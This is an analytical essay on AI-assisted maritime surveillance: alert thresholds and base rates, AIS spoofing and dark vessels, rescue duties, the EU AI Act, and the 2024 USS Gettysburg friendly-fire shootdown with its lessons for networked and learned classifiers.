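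These methods detect differences from past traffic, not crime, and researchers have few confirmed crimes against which to test them. To address this shortage, Oliva, Tomei and Setola (2026), in *Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps*, distorted real Baltic tracks to create artificial anomalies, some of them near undersea infrastructure. Their classifier achieved a ROC AUC of 0.837, which means that it ranks a randomly chosen anomalous track above a randomly chosen normal one about 84 per cent of the time. That is a respectable result, but the data set contained equal numbers of normal and artificially anomalous tracks, whereas real smugglers are much rarer and may behave differently.

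A detector that flags few position reports can still flag most vessels. *Federated Learning and Trajectory Compression for Enhanced AIS Coverage* (2025) ran a detector on one day of Danish AIS data and flagged 5,920 of 168,829 position reports, or 3.5 per cent, but these came from 72 of the 94 vessels. The paper used the flags to decide which positions to keep when compressing data, so flagging so many vessels did no harm. A coastguard that treated every flagged vessel as suspicious would have had to investigate about three-quarters of them all.

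### Vessels that do not broadcast

Satellite radar can find ships that AIS does not show. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, used neural networks to find vessels in radar images of coastal waters from 2017 to 2021, then compared the detections with 53 billion AIS positions. They found that 72 to 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels and 21 to 30 per cent of transport and energy vessels did not appear in public tracking data.

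One satellite radar method detected more than 90 per cent of vessels at least 50 metres long and more than 70 per cent of those 25 metres long. It works for most objects longer than 15 metres. Many skiffs and rubber boats are shorter than that, so satellite radar is most likely to miss the vessels that smugglers and migrants often use.

A ship without an AIS signal, often called "dark", may be doing nothing wrong. International rules require AIS mainly on passenger ships and on ships above 300 gross tons (a measure of internal volume), and national rules for fishing boats vary. Some ships broadcast in places where satellites receive AIS badly. A master may also switch off the transmitter where broadcasting would help pirates. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) proposes first estimating a vessel's class and tonnage from the radar image to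 work out whether it should be broadcasting. Without that step, a centre would treat thousands of law-abiding fishing crews as suspects.

Even ships that normally broadcast AIS signals often stop transmitting. Pole Star, a company that sells ship-tracking data, counted 266,119 such gaps between January and May 2026, about 1,760 a day, of which 33,045 lasted more than a week (ExecutiveBiz's *Pole Star Analysts* (2026)). It rates only 1,913 of 102,075 vessels as high or very high risk. Pole Star has an interest in selling such ratings, and outsiders cannot tell from these figures how many of the 1,913 had done anything wrong.

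A case in Panama is more encouraging. *The ocean is awash in data. The challenge is seeing what matters*, a sponsored article in Grist, reports that in January 2025 satellite and tracking data revealed 14 longline fishing vessels operating in a protected area where fishing was illegal. The authorities used the data to help build cases against several of the vessels, which led to the largest seizure for illegal fishing in the country's marine protected areas. A vessel's presence in a closed area for months is much stronger evidence of illegal fishing than a missing tracking signal or unusual behavior.

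### False positions

A vessel can broadcast a false position over AIS. Sometimes the crew or owner alters the message while the ship's own navigation works normally. In other cases, somebody ashore or in an aircraft transmits counterfeit GPS signals, so every receiver in range calculates a wrong position, which the ships then broadcast without knowing it is false. These crews are victims, but their ships' tracks can look as suspicious as deliberately falsified ones.

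Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, describe software that distinguishes GPS interference from other false position reports. It predicts each ship's next position from its speed and heading, and flags reports that are more than 5 km from the prediction, imply a speed above 60 knots or place the ship on land. It then checks whether the reported positions of many independent ships jumped at the same time in the same area. In data from more than 367,000 vessels over the winter of 2024–25, they found 31 such areas, 22 of them with strong evidence of GPS interference. One was in the Red Sea, where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground a few months later after following false positions.

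Raymaker and colleagues also ran the method on 22 of the world's busiest ports, none of which had reported interference. The median share of vessels flagged was below 0.1 per cent, and no port exceeded 1 per cent. This very low rate of false alarms depends on strict criteria. The method flags a ship only if at least 70 per cent of its positions over half an hour look impossible. They acknowledge that it misses smaller or shorter deceptions. When they relaxed the criteria to count any single impossible position, the peak number of affected ships in the Gulf of Mexico rose from 13 to 1,196.

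Some ships deliberately falsify their positions. The sanctioned tanker *Hyperion* broadcast positions on land near Vladivostok while other ships nearby reported normally. Depending on the threshold, Raymaker and colleagues identify between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that probably did something similar. But a ship that misreports alone may also have a faulty transmitter, or another ship may be using its identity number. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) warns that software can mistake communication faults for interference, and *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) flagged events around Amsterdam, Stockholm and Fort Lauderdale that may be data errors. Before accusing a crew of lying, an analyst should at least check what neighbouring ships reported. Other ships and centres may already have copied the false position,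 as the next section discusses.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose that a centre follows 50,000 tracks a day, of which 25 belong to smugglers. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the smugglers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other vessels:

correct alerts = 25 × 0.90 = 22.5

false alerts = 49,975 × 0.02 = 999.5

The detector raises about 1,022 alerts, of which about 2 per cent are correct. Six analysts working eight hours each have 2,880 minutes in total, or about 2.8 minutes per alert. Raising the threshold, so that the software flags only tracks with higher scores, changes the number of alerts, the percentage that are correct and the time analysts have for each alert.

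| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers flagged | 90% | 60% |
| Other vessels wrongly flagged | 2% | 0.2% |
| Alerts a day | 1,022 | 115 |
| Alerts that are correct | 2% | 13% |
| Time for each alert | 2.8 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Innocent vessels flagged | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| Smugglers missed | 2 or 3 | 10 |

Most alerts are wrong at either setting because smugglers are rare. It is a base-rate fallacy to assume that a detector that correctly clears 98 per cent of innocent vessels will also be right in most of its alerts. For half the alerts to be correct while still catching 90 per cent of smugglers, the detector could wrongly flag only one innocent vessel in about 2,200. Computer security has the same problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large operation in which about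 0.01 per cent of daily alerts came from real attacks.

The 2 per cent false alarm rate in the example is not pessimistic. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tests a method for spotting uncrewed attack boats disguised as ordinary craft. The method compares the type of boat a camera identifies with the way the boat moves on radar, and it raised false alarms in 4.9 per cent of encounters. It is meant for guarding a particular site, so the figure does not carry over to a whole coast, but it gives an idea of what current systems achieve.

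The table also leaves out how frequent false alarms affect analysts. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67 per cent of them. Security analysts learn to ignore whole classes of alert that usually have an innocent explanation, and surveillance analysts would probably do the same. If those with 2.8 minutes recognised half of the correct alerts, they would find about 11 smugglers. With 25 minutes they might recognise 80 per cent and find 12, despite the stricter threshold. These recognition rates are invented, but a centre could measure its own by slipping known cases into the queue.

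The looser threshold exposes about 900 more innocent crews a day to suspicion, while the stricter one lets seven or eight more smugglers past. Engineers can calculate these consequences, but not which setting is right. That depends on whether the smugglers carry untaxed cigarettes or explosives, for example, and on what happens to the crews. The looser setting does innocent sailors very little harm if an alert only leads an analyst to look at a track again, but much more if it leads to an armed boarding. Somebody with authority over the whole operation should therefore set the threshold and record the reasons, instead of accepting the supplier's default.

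The choice also depends on money. Spending 25 minutes on every alert at the looser setting would take about 53 analysts. An authority that says it cannot avoid missing ten smugglers may mean that it has decided not to hire the 47 additional analysts it would need.

### What an alert justifies

When an alert is only 2 per cent likely to be right, the sensible response is to look more closely. If the centre sends an aircraft to all 1,022 vessels, and the camera operator correctly confirms 90 per cent of the smugglers and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the others, about 70 vessels will be confirmed, of which 20 are smugglers. The chance that an alert is right then rises from 2 to 29 per cent. This gain depends on the second check being independent, because an operator who is told that a boat is a smuggler before seeing it may find what he expects.

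A simple comparison sets the minimum evidence for each step. If *p* is the probability that the vessel is guilty, acting makes sense only when

*p* × harm prevented by acting > (1 − *p*) × harm done to an innocent vessel

Taking another satellite picture does almost no harm, so even a small *p* is enough to justify it. A radio call does little more harm. Boarding a vessel delays and frightens the people aboard and sometimes leads to violence, and shooting may kill them. Weighing *p* against the likely harm can rule out force, but even a high *p* cannot authorise it, because the limits set in the *Saiga* case apply however certain the police are that a suspect is smuggling.

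US Coast Guard records give some idea of how often suspicion is wrong even after this filtering. Between September 2024 and early October 2025, Coast Guard vessels stopped 212 boats suspected of carrying drugs to the United States. Of these, 41 carried no contraband, and 24 of those showed no sign of any federal crime, according to the service's letter to Senator Rand Paul (reproduced in Malashenko, 2025, *Coast Guard Did NOT Report 21% Of Suspected Trafficking Boats*). Coast Guard crews used non-lethal force 105 times and never used lethal force. *Is Rand Paul right that a quarter of Coast Guard searches* (Putterman, 2025) reports that the share of searches that disrupted a drug run rose from 59 per cent in 2021 to 73 per cent in 2024, though it is unclear what the Coast Guard counts as a disruption.

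About one in five of the boats the Coast Guard suspected was thus carrying nothing illegal, and everyone aboard survived. Since September 2025 the US military has instead been destroying boats that it suspects of smuggling drugs. Rios, Schmitz and Stiles (2026) report in *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* that it had destroyed at least 81 vessels by 1 December 2026. If the Coast Guard's proportions held for these vessels, about 16 would have carried no contraband, and nine would have had no apparent connection with crime. The proportions may not hold, because those who order strikes may demand more certainty than those who order searches, as the drug policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins told Putterman.

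Nobody outside the government can check whether they do. Officials cited intelligence and known smuggling routes for one strike that killed five people, but offered no evidence that the boat carried drugs (CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people*). They did not mention AI, and nothing in these accounts shows that software chose the boats. President Trump has said that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels, which many legal scholars dispute. Fortune (2025) reports that relatives and neighbours of four of the dead said the men were mostly labourers and fishermen earning $500 a trip. DNA India's *Six killed after US forces strike narco-trafficking vessel in Caribbean* (2026) reports that Ecuadorian fishermen who survived a strike have sued. A missile usually kills the crew and destroys the evidence that could have led a boarding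 party to release them.

### A whaling boat through a periscope

A closer look often means examining a camera image, and software may advise the person doing this too. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, works through such a case in detail.

In the scenario, a submarine on a surveillance mission scans the horizon with a camera mast. An attack is unlikely but possible. The software finds three vessels, labels two as civilian and cannot classify the third. It alerts the officer and explains that misidentifying the vessel could lead to harm to the submarine or to civilians. When the officer clicks to analyse the vessel, the system logs the click and displays heat maps marking the parts of the image that most influenced each label. It also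 simulates both possibilities, predicting a risk of collision if the vessel is a fishing boat and an attack if it is a warship. The officer zooms in on the bow, recognises a whaling harpoon and orders the submarine to dive out of the way.

The researchers tested a classifier on a real photograph of a whaling ship. They had trained it on the 20 most common classes in a Jane's database of fighting ships. It gave the whaler 28 per cent for "training ship", which they treat as more or less civilian, and 20 per cent for "patrol boat". To make heat maps, they repeatedly hid random parts of the picture and recorded how the scores changed. The harpoon raised the military score, while the rigging raised the civilian one.

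HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB apply five principles to the design:

- **Traceability** means that the officer can follow how the system reached its result, and that reviewers can later examine the log.
- **Proportionality** means weighing the threat against the risks of a response, within the law and the rules of engagement.
- **Governability** means that the officer can override the system or switch it off.
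- **Responsibility** stays with the officer who decides, but engineers also answer for building a system that reports its own uncertainty.
- **Reliability** includes high detection rates, acceptable false alarm rates and a warning when the result is ambiguous.

The whaler poses a problem for the last principle. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB suppose that the classifier's training data contained no whaling boats, and they count this as a bias in the data. This kind of classifier divides its confidence among the classes it was trained on, so it cannot output "none of these". In this case the scores were low and close together, which triggered the warning. However, an unfamiliar boat that closely resembles something in the training set can receive a high score for the wrong class. No warning then appears, so the design offers less protection against confident errors than against uncertain classifications.

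The study shows that engineers could build such a display, but it relies on one image they chose because it illustrated the problem. It includes no trial with officers and no error rates for the classifier, so its claim that the system shortens the time needed for a responsible decision is untested. An officer who zoomed in might have recognised the harpoon just as quickly. A proper test would show officers many unfamiliar boats, some with misleadingly high scores, and compare their decisions with and without the software.

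### Who attracts suspicion

Gaps in the training data affect common vessels as well as rare ones such as whaling boats. AIS data suggest that Europe and Asia do similar amounts of industrial fishing, but Asia had 70 per cent of the fishing vessels in the radar images that Paolo and colleagues analysed. In the Mediterranean, AIS shows more than ten times as many fishing hours in European waters as in African ones, while radar shows the two sides as fairly balanced. A model that learned normal traffic from AIS alone would have far too few examples of North African boats and would probably rate them as more unusual than they are.

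Error rates can differ between groups even when the average looks acceptable. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, the false alarm rate for recreational boats was 12.3 per cent, two and a half times the overall rate. If each passage carried that risk, a motorboat owner who passed the guarded site daily would set off three or four false alarms a month. The operator could raise the threshold for recreational boats, but those are the boats an attacker is most likely to imitate. The paper recommends using the flags only to set priorities, and publishing error rates for each class as well as overall.

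A tanker with a record of false positions deserves more attention than a ferry, but unequal attention becomes a problem when past suspicion is used as evidence for future suspicion. If patrols mostly inspect small boats from one coast, most confirmed smugglers in the records will come from that coast, and a model trained on those records will direct patrols back there. Authorities can test for this by inspecting some vessels at random and comparing how often searches succeed in each group. If searches of migrant or fishing boats find contraband much less often than searches of yachts, patrols are probably stopping those boats on weaker grounds.

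*Maritime Security in a Technological Era* (Islam, 2024) lists infringement of privacy among the risks of new surveillance technology at sea. A container ship has a weak claim to keep its position secret, since other ships need it to avoid a collision, but months of tracks from a small fishing boat can show where a family lives, when its members are away, and which fishing grounds the skipper keeps from competitors. AIS exists largely to prevent collisions, and few crews who switch it on expect an agency to store their movements for years and score them for suspicion. Deleting unremarkable tracks after a short period would help protect their privacy. A centre still needs some rejected tracks to find out what its filters miss, but a small random sample without names would usually be enough.

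### Boats in trouble

Like a smuggling boat, a crowded migrant boat is small, broadcasts no signal, often travels at night and avoids the usual routes. A boat that software flags as suspicious may therefore be carrying people who need rescue.

The law of the sea requires states to make their ships' masters help anyone in danger of being lost and go to people they learn are in distress, as far as they can without seriously endangering their own ship. Coastal states must also support an adequate search and rescue service. Under the international search and rescue convention, the duty applies whatever the nationality or status of the people in danger. Rescue services need not wait until they are certain of danger, as the convention describes two phases that come before the "distress phase", when it is reasonably certain that people face grave and imminent danger. These are an "uncertainty phase",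 when a vessel's safety is in doubt, and an "alert phase", when there is reason to fear for it.

In February 2023 an aircraft from Frontex, the EU's border agency, spotted a boat heading for southern Italy. Only one person was visible on deck, but thermal images suggested that more were below. Italian authorities first treated the boat as a police matter, and two patrol boats turned back because of bad weather. The boat broke up off Cutro the next morning, and at least 94 people died. Nobody has shown that AI played a part. Sending the report to rescuers as a possible emergency might have helped, but better detection would not have, since the aircraft had already found the boat.

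A surveillance system should score the danger a boat is in separately from how suspicious it looks. Signs of danger include drifting, many people on a small boat, a failing engine and a worsening forecast. The threshold for these should be low, because wasting fuel on an unnecessary check is better than letting people die in a missed wreck. Once the software flags a boat as possibly in trouble, the authority has a duty to have a person check the case promptly and, if doubt remains, call the rescue centre. It should also keep track of the boat until somebody reaches it or establishes that it is safe. It should do all this without delay even if it suspects the crew of smuggling.

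The law has not settled what an authority owes when its system flagged a boat but nobody read the alert. One argument against a duty to act is that such a duty depends on knowledge, which an unread alert does not provide. Another is that liability might discourage authorities from buying such systems. However, the authority chose the alert threshold and the number of analysts, so it is partly responsible for not knowing. This counterargument is convincing when the system was built to recognise boats in trouble and the alert went unread for hours, but much weaker when a boat appears in stored footage that no software was designed to search. Authorities could avoid much of the problem by setting a time limit for staff to open every distress alert.

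### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore does not apply to a classifier that a navy uses only to find enemy submarines. The exemption does not cover the same software when a coastguard, or a navy that patrols fisheries or borders, uses it for law enforcement.

The Act classifies several uses of AI in migration and border control as "high-risk", including assessing the risks posed by people who intend to enter the EU and detecting, recognising or identifying people at the border. Such systems need logs, human oversight and sufficiently representative training data, the last of which is directly relevant to the problem of missing boats. But because the wording refers to people, it easily covers a tool that finds migrants in thermal images and may not cover one that scores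 vessel tracks, even when the vessels are full of migrants. Tools for inspecting fishing boats are even harder to fit into the list.

The EU AI Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025. One forbids using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The Act's explanatory text excludes from this ban any risk analysis that does not profile individuals, such as using known trafficking routes to predict where smugglers hide drugs. Most scoring of vessels therefore probably remains legal.

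The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including border control, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Until then, crews and migrants who want to challenge how a border system treated them have to rely mainly on data protection law, human rights law and the law of the sea.

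## Connected ships, sensors and networks

A false AIS position usually spreads beyond one system. A coast station, a satellite and a passing warship may all receive and relay the same broadcast, so an analyst who checks three databases may find three matching records that all came from one faulty transmitter. Military networks carry much better data than AIS, but their users also cannot tell from agreement on a shared display how many separate observations support it.

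### How a track travels

Warships and aircraft exchange tracks over a tactical data link, a radio network that carries short standard messages between their computers. NATO forces mostly use one called Link 16. When a destroyer's radar detects an aircraft 60 miles from an aircraft carrier, the destroyer's combat system creates a numbered track and broadcasts it. The carrier's computer compares the message with the tracks it already holds. If one of them is close enough in position, height and speed, the computer treats both as the same object and shows a single symbol. Otherwise it adds a new symbol for an aircraft that nobody on the carrier has detected.

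Normally only the ship or aircraft with the best data on an object reports it, which limits duplicate reports on the network. Friendly units also broadcast their own position and identity, so a jet on Link 16 appears as a friend without anyone identifying it. A US system called Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) shares radar measurements instead of finished tracks. Each ship then calculates the track from all the shared measurements, often precisely enough to aim at something its own radar tracks poorly.

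Delay is one source of error. An aircraft at 300 knots covers a nautical mile in 12 seconds, so the computer has to move a 12-second-old report forward along the aircraft's course before comparing it with other reports. If the pilot has turned in the meantime, the prediction is wrong. Engineers allow for this by accepting matches within a certain distance, but in crowded airspace no distance prevents both of the errors that can result. If the distance is too small, one aircraft can appear as two symbols, perhaps one marked friend and the other unknown. Stretching it too far can give a missile the label of a friendly jet flying nearby.

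A wrong match is especially dangerous because it looks like confirmation. GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress, investigated a case from the 1991 Gulf War in which an Apache helicopter commander gave the wrong position for some vehicles, and that position happened to match a reported enemy sighting. The ground commander relied on the match and authorised an attack, which killed two American soldiers and wounded six. Friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American combat deaths in that war, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There*.

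When a link fails and reports on an aircraft stop arriving, software can delete the aircraft's symbol from the display or keep moving it along its last known course. Deleting the symbol hides an aircraft that is still there, while moving it may show an aircraft where there is none and will mislead the crew unless the display marks the position as an estimate.

When ships share a track, its identity loses more detail than its position. The position usually comes with a figure for its accuracy, but the identity is sent only as a category, such as friend, unknown or hostile. An officer may have chosen "hostile" after a long argument with the radar operator, but the next ship receives only the word. The chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship's cargo was similarly passed on without a record of how it arose.

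### Two reports or one report twice

Suppose that a contact has a 10 per cent chance of being hostile, and another ship reports it as hostile. Such a report is ten times likelier if the contact really is hostile than if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard method of updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds:

odds before any report = 10 : 90 = 1 : 9

odds after one report = 10 : 9, a chance of 10 ÷ 19 = 53%

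odds after two independent reports = 100 : 9, a chance of 100 ÷ 109 = 92%

If the second report just repeats the first, it adds no evidence, and the correct figure is still 53 per cent. But software that counts every message as new will show 92 per cent.

| Evidence received | Correct chance that the contact is hostile | Chance if software counts every message as new |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 53% | 53% |
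| Two independent reports | 92% | 92% |
| One report, repeated once | 53% | 92% |
| One report, repeated twice | 53% | 99% |

A captain who fires at 92 per cent accuracy will be wrong about once in 12 times, which he may accept if a missile could sink his ship. At 53 per cent, his screen will look the same, but he will be wrong almost half the time.

Two reports are independent if a mistake in one does not make the same mistake in the other more likely. Reports from different ships may not be independent even if the ships have separate radars, because both crews may have read the same intelligence warning or their ships may run the same identification software. If this overlap means that the second report only doubles the odds, the chance that the reports are correct rises from about 53 to 69 per cent. No crew knows precisely how much a second report should change the odds, but a crew that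 does not notice the overlap will be too confident.

Link 16 prevents much repetition within its own network by allowing only one unit to report each track. Repeats mostly occur when information moves between channels, for example when an officer hears over the radio what is already on his screen, or when an intelligence summary draws on yesterday's tracks. Software can remove them if every report records its origin. If the origin is unknown, engineers can use cautious methods that do not raise confidence when reports agree, although these also discard some genuine confirmation.

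A missing IFF reply can mislead a crew too. Suppose the same contact, with a 10 per cent chance of being hostile, is either a missile, which never replies, or a friendly aircraft. If the equipment misses 2 per cent of friendly replies, a missing reply is 50 times more likely from a missile than from a friendly aircraft, and the chance that the contact is hostile rises to 85 per cent. If a fault makes the equipment miss half of all friendly replies, a missing reply is only twice as likely from a missile, and the chance rises to 18 per cent. These rates are invented, but the crew sees the same blank field in both cases, so they have to know how reliably their equipment is working to interpret it.

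### The *Gettysburg* shootdown

Early on 22 December 2024 local time (about 23:25 GMT on 21 December), the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected just before the missile hit. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire on it. The Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025, and Air Force Times gives a detailed account of it.

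The *Gettysburg* directed air and missile defence for the whole strike group (the carrier and its escorts), while an officer on the *Truman* controlled the fighters. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) calls this division a small but crucial disconnect, because it worked only if the two ships coordinated closely. They had little practice, since the *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a joint exercise from ten days to two (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment*, 2025).

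The equipment on USS Gettysburg had been failing for weeks. Early in the deployment, the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the system the cruiser used to share tracks and identities, according to a Business Insider report reposted by Ubiratã Online. Investigators also found that the ship had lost Link 16 many times. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists several IFF faults: old data stayed on the display, encrypted replies did not appear, IFF data did not match CEC data, and some tracks spiralled.

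An officer's log recorded an average of 11 IFF faults a day in the week before the shootdown. In the last five hours, the crew reset the system after five more failures but did not report them to their superiors, although the group's standing orders required working IFF. A Navy publication quoted by Shukla may help explain why such faults escape attention. It defines an equipment "casualty" partly as a fault that the crew cannot correct within 48 hours, so a fault that disappears after a reset may never count as one, even if it keeps returning.

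On the evening of 21 December the group launched its first strike on the Houthis. The cruiser *Gettysburg* had taken no part in planning it, and its crew had a couple of printed slides that left out the plan for the defending fighters. The ship's Link 16 was down from about 18:00 GMT until just after 21:00. The Houthis retaliated sooner than expected, so the carrier sent some of the strike jets to hunt drones and missiles. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised and called his superiors to express concern. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports, citing a US official, that the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two drones. By 21:51 the strike aircraft were back on the carrier. Some fighters, the tankers and an E-2D radar aircraft were still flying, but observers on the *Gettysburg* thought every friendly aircraft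 had landed.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch then changed in the combat information centre and that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. At the same time, the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the E-2D was having radar trouble. The returning jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as unknown contacts, and the crew mistook them for anti-ship missiles.

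According to Shukla's chronology, the *Gettysburg* detected the two tracks at 23:23, and its crew announced a minute later that they were engaging one. The captain and two of his officers took part in the decision, which they regarded as self-defence. The first jet was flying at 300 knots and 2,000 feet, about half the speed of the subsonic missile in the earlier calculation and far higher than a sea-skimming missile. It had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its speed and height gave the ship's crew good reason to ask the carrier about it, though they did not prove that it was friendly. The ship fired the second missile about 40 seconds after the first.

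People elsewhere in the group began to see the mistake at about 23:25, when a military lawyer on the staff noticed friendly symbols on what the group had labelled an enemy missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, who was overseeing the fight for the admiral, gave no order to cease fire. According to TWZ, calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. Nobody had warned the approaching helicopter's crew, and the flash of the first launch overwhelmed their night-vision goggles.

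Investigators attributed the shootdown partly to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. But they found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. As on the *Vincennes*, correct information was available but did not change the captain's decision.

Before the Navy released its findings, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, published a more specific explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote that IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and electronic warfare messages had all been getting stuck in the same part of the ship's Aegis system, and that the Navy had delivered the software without telling the crew about its faults. He also wrote that one operator had received a friendly reply from the jet earlier, and that another recognised its radar emissions but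 reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking. Eyer relied on unnamed sources. The released findings confirm problems with IFF, CEC and Link 16 position reports, but not the rest of his account. If he is right, several signs that no friendly aircraft was there had a single cause, though they looked separate to the captain.

### Findings and repairs

The investigators mostly blamed the captain. They concluded that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him and that his team could not help him regain a clear picture of the situation, but held that he could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and his crew's training. They also found that the admiral commanding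 the group should have stopped the second shot. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that they found fault throughout the chain of command, including too much reliance on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, also blamed himself. When he signed off on the investigation, he wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk the group had built up through poor equipment and limited proficiency, and that a better assessment would have prompted more questions and better support. The admission matters because only someone above the ship in the chain of command could have kept it out of the air-defence role until it was ready.

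U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), puts less weight on equipment. It cites too little joint training, a lack of cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly enough to stop a mistake. It does not mention IFF or Link 16, so someone who read only the summary would think that people had misread accurate tactical information.

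Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times says that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times notes that he had served a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report does not say whether he lost his command for cause. The Navy blacked out the names of those responsible and any penalties. A senior official said that everyone involved had faced "accountability actions" but that he felt no obligation to publish them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the penalties matched the findings or fell mainly on the ship's crew. Investigators found that some of the aircrew had shared their accounts, which later reached social media, because they thought nobody was being held to account or preventing a repeat.

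Officials told TWZ that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and had started 15 training initiatives. They had also found that the IFF problem affected other ships. In April 2026, Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson said that the Navy was sending software improvements to deployed ships faster than ever (Taylor (2026), in *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*). A new version of the combat system, delivered in May, begins a planned six-month cycle of updates (Taylor (2026), in *Integrated Combat System baseline delivered to U.S. Navy by Lockheed Martin*). Regular updates shorten the time a crew must work with a known fault. They can also introduce a new fault on every ship, so each version should come with a list of its known defects in language that watch officers understand.

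### What carries over to AI

The public record of the *Gettysburg* case describes failures of networked automation and command. The systems that investigators named are older technology, and nothing in the released findings indicates that machine learning was involved, although redactions leave gaps.

Missing data is also a danger with AI. If the cruiser had used a learned threat classifier fed by its combat system, the classifier would have received data on an unknown contact that approached during an attack, gave no IFF reply and appeared on no list of friendly aircraft. Unless engineers had trained it on cases in which IFF had failed, it might well have labelled the jet hostile. The captain could then have taken its score as a second opinion, although the score was based on the same missing reply that had already misled his crew.

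Shared software also matters more as navies adopt AI. If every ship in a group runs the same model, several may misidentify the same aircraft even though each has its own radar, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. The IFF fault that officials found across the fleet is an earlier case of one defect affecting many ships. A navy could reduce this risk by using different models on different ships, but this would require more testing and make the fleet less predictable.

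Other parts of the case are poor guides to AI. Engineers can trace a stuck message to a piece of code, correct it and test the correction. They usually cannot do this with a model that misclassifies an unusual contact, and retraining may remove one error while adding others. The shootdown also provides no evidence of how often learned systems misidentify aircraft. The cruiser's officers missed a planning meeting, which a better classifier would not have prevented. Software that compared the two ships' displays might have detected that one showed friendly contacts where the other showed missiles, but an ordinary rule could do that without machine learning.

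### What connection gives and what it costs

Cutting ships off from the network would not make them safer, because a working connection can supply an observation from another angle and let somebody under less pressure stop an attack. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after identifying the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. Shukla notes that the British inquiry blamed, among other things, a lack of communications equipment, which left the battery's crew without the wider air picture. The *Gettysburg*'s crew likewise needed information that was available on the carrier.

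Connecting ships also exposes them to attack through the network. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading or forging messages, but an intruder who controlled one trusted terminal could add a false track or relabel a real one, and other ships would accept it as genuine. Jamming is cruder and easier to notice. Officers should be able to guard against both by switching to a display that uses only their own ship's sensors. A track that disappears from that display may still be real, since another ship's sensors may reach farther, but the officers then know they are relying on somebody else's observation.

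Authority can also become unclear. The strike group used "command by negation", under which a subordinate commander announces an action and carries it out unless a superior forbids it. This saves time, but it treats silence as consent, even when the superior is distracted or the link has failed. Shukla argues that the method suits a force whose systems all work, and that the group should have imposed tighter control once it had problems with IFF and its data links. But a supersonic missile may leave no time to ask permission. A narrower rule would meet most of this objection. While friendly aircraft are still flying and IFF is unreliable, a ship should call the carrier before firing at anything on the aircraft's return route, unless impact is too close to wait for an answer.

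### What crews need to see and hear

When an officer proposes to fire at a track, the display should show which sensor produced it, how old the latest data are, who assigned the identity and on what evidence. Repeated reports should appear as one source. On the *Gettysburg*, such a record might have shown the captain that the missile label was based on a missing reply and his own crew's judgment. Full histories for hundreds of tracks would clutter the screen and take up radio capacity, so the system can hold them back until someone selects a target.

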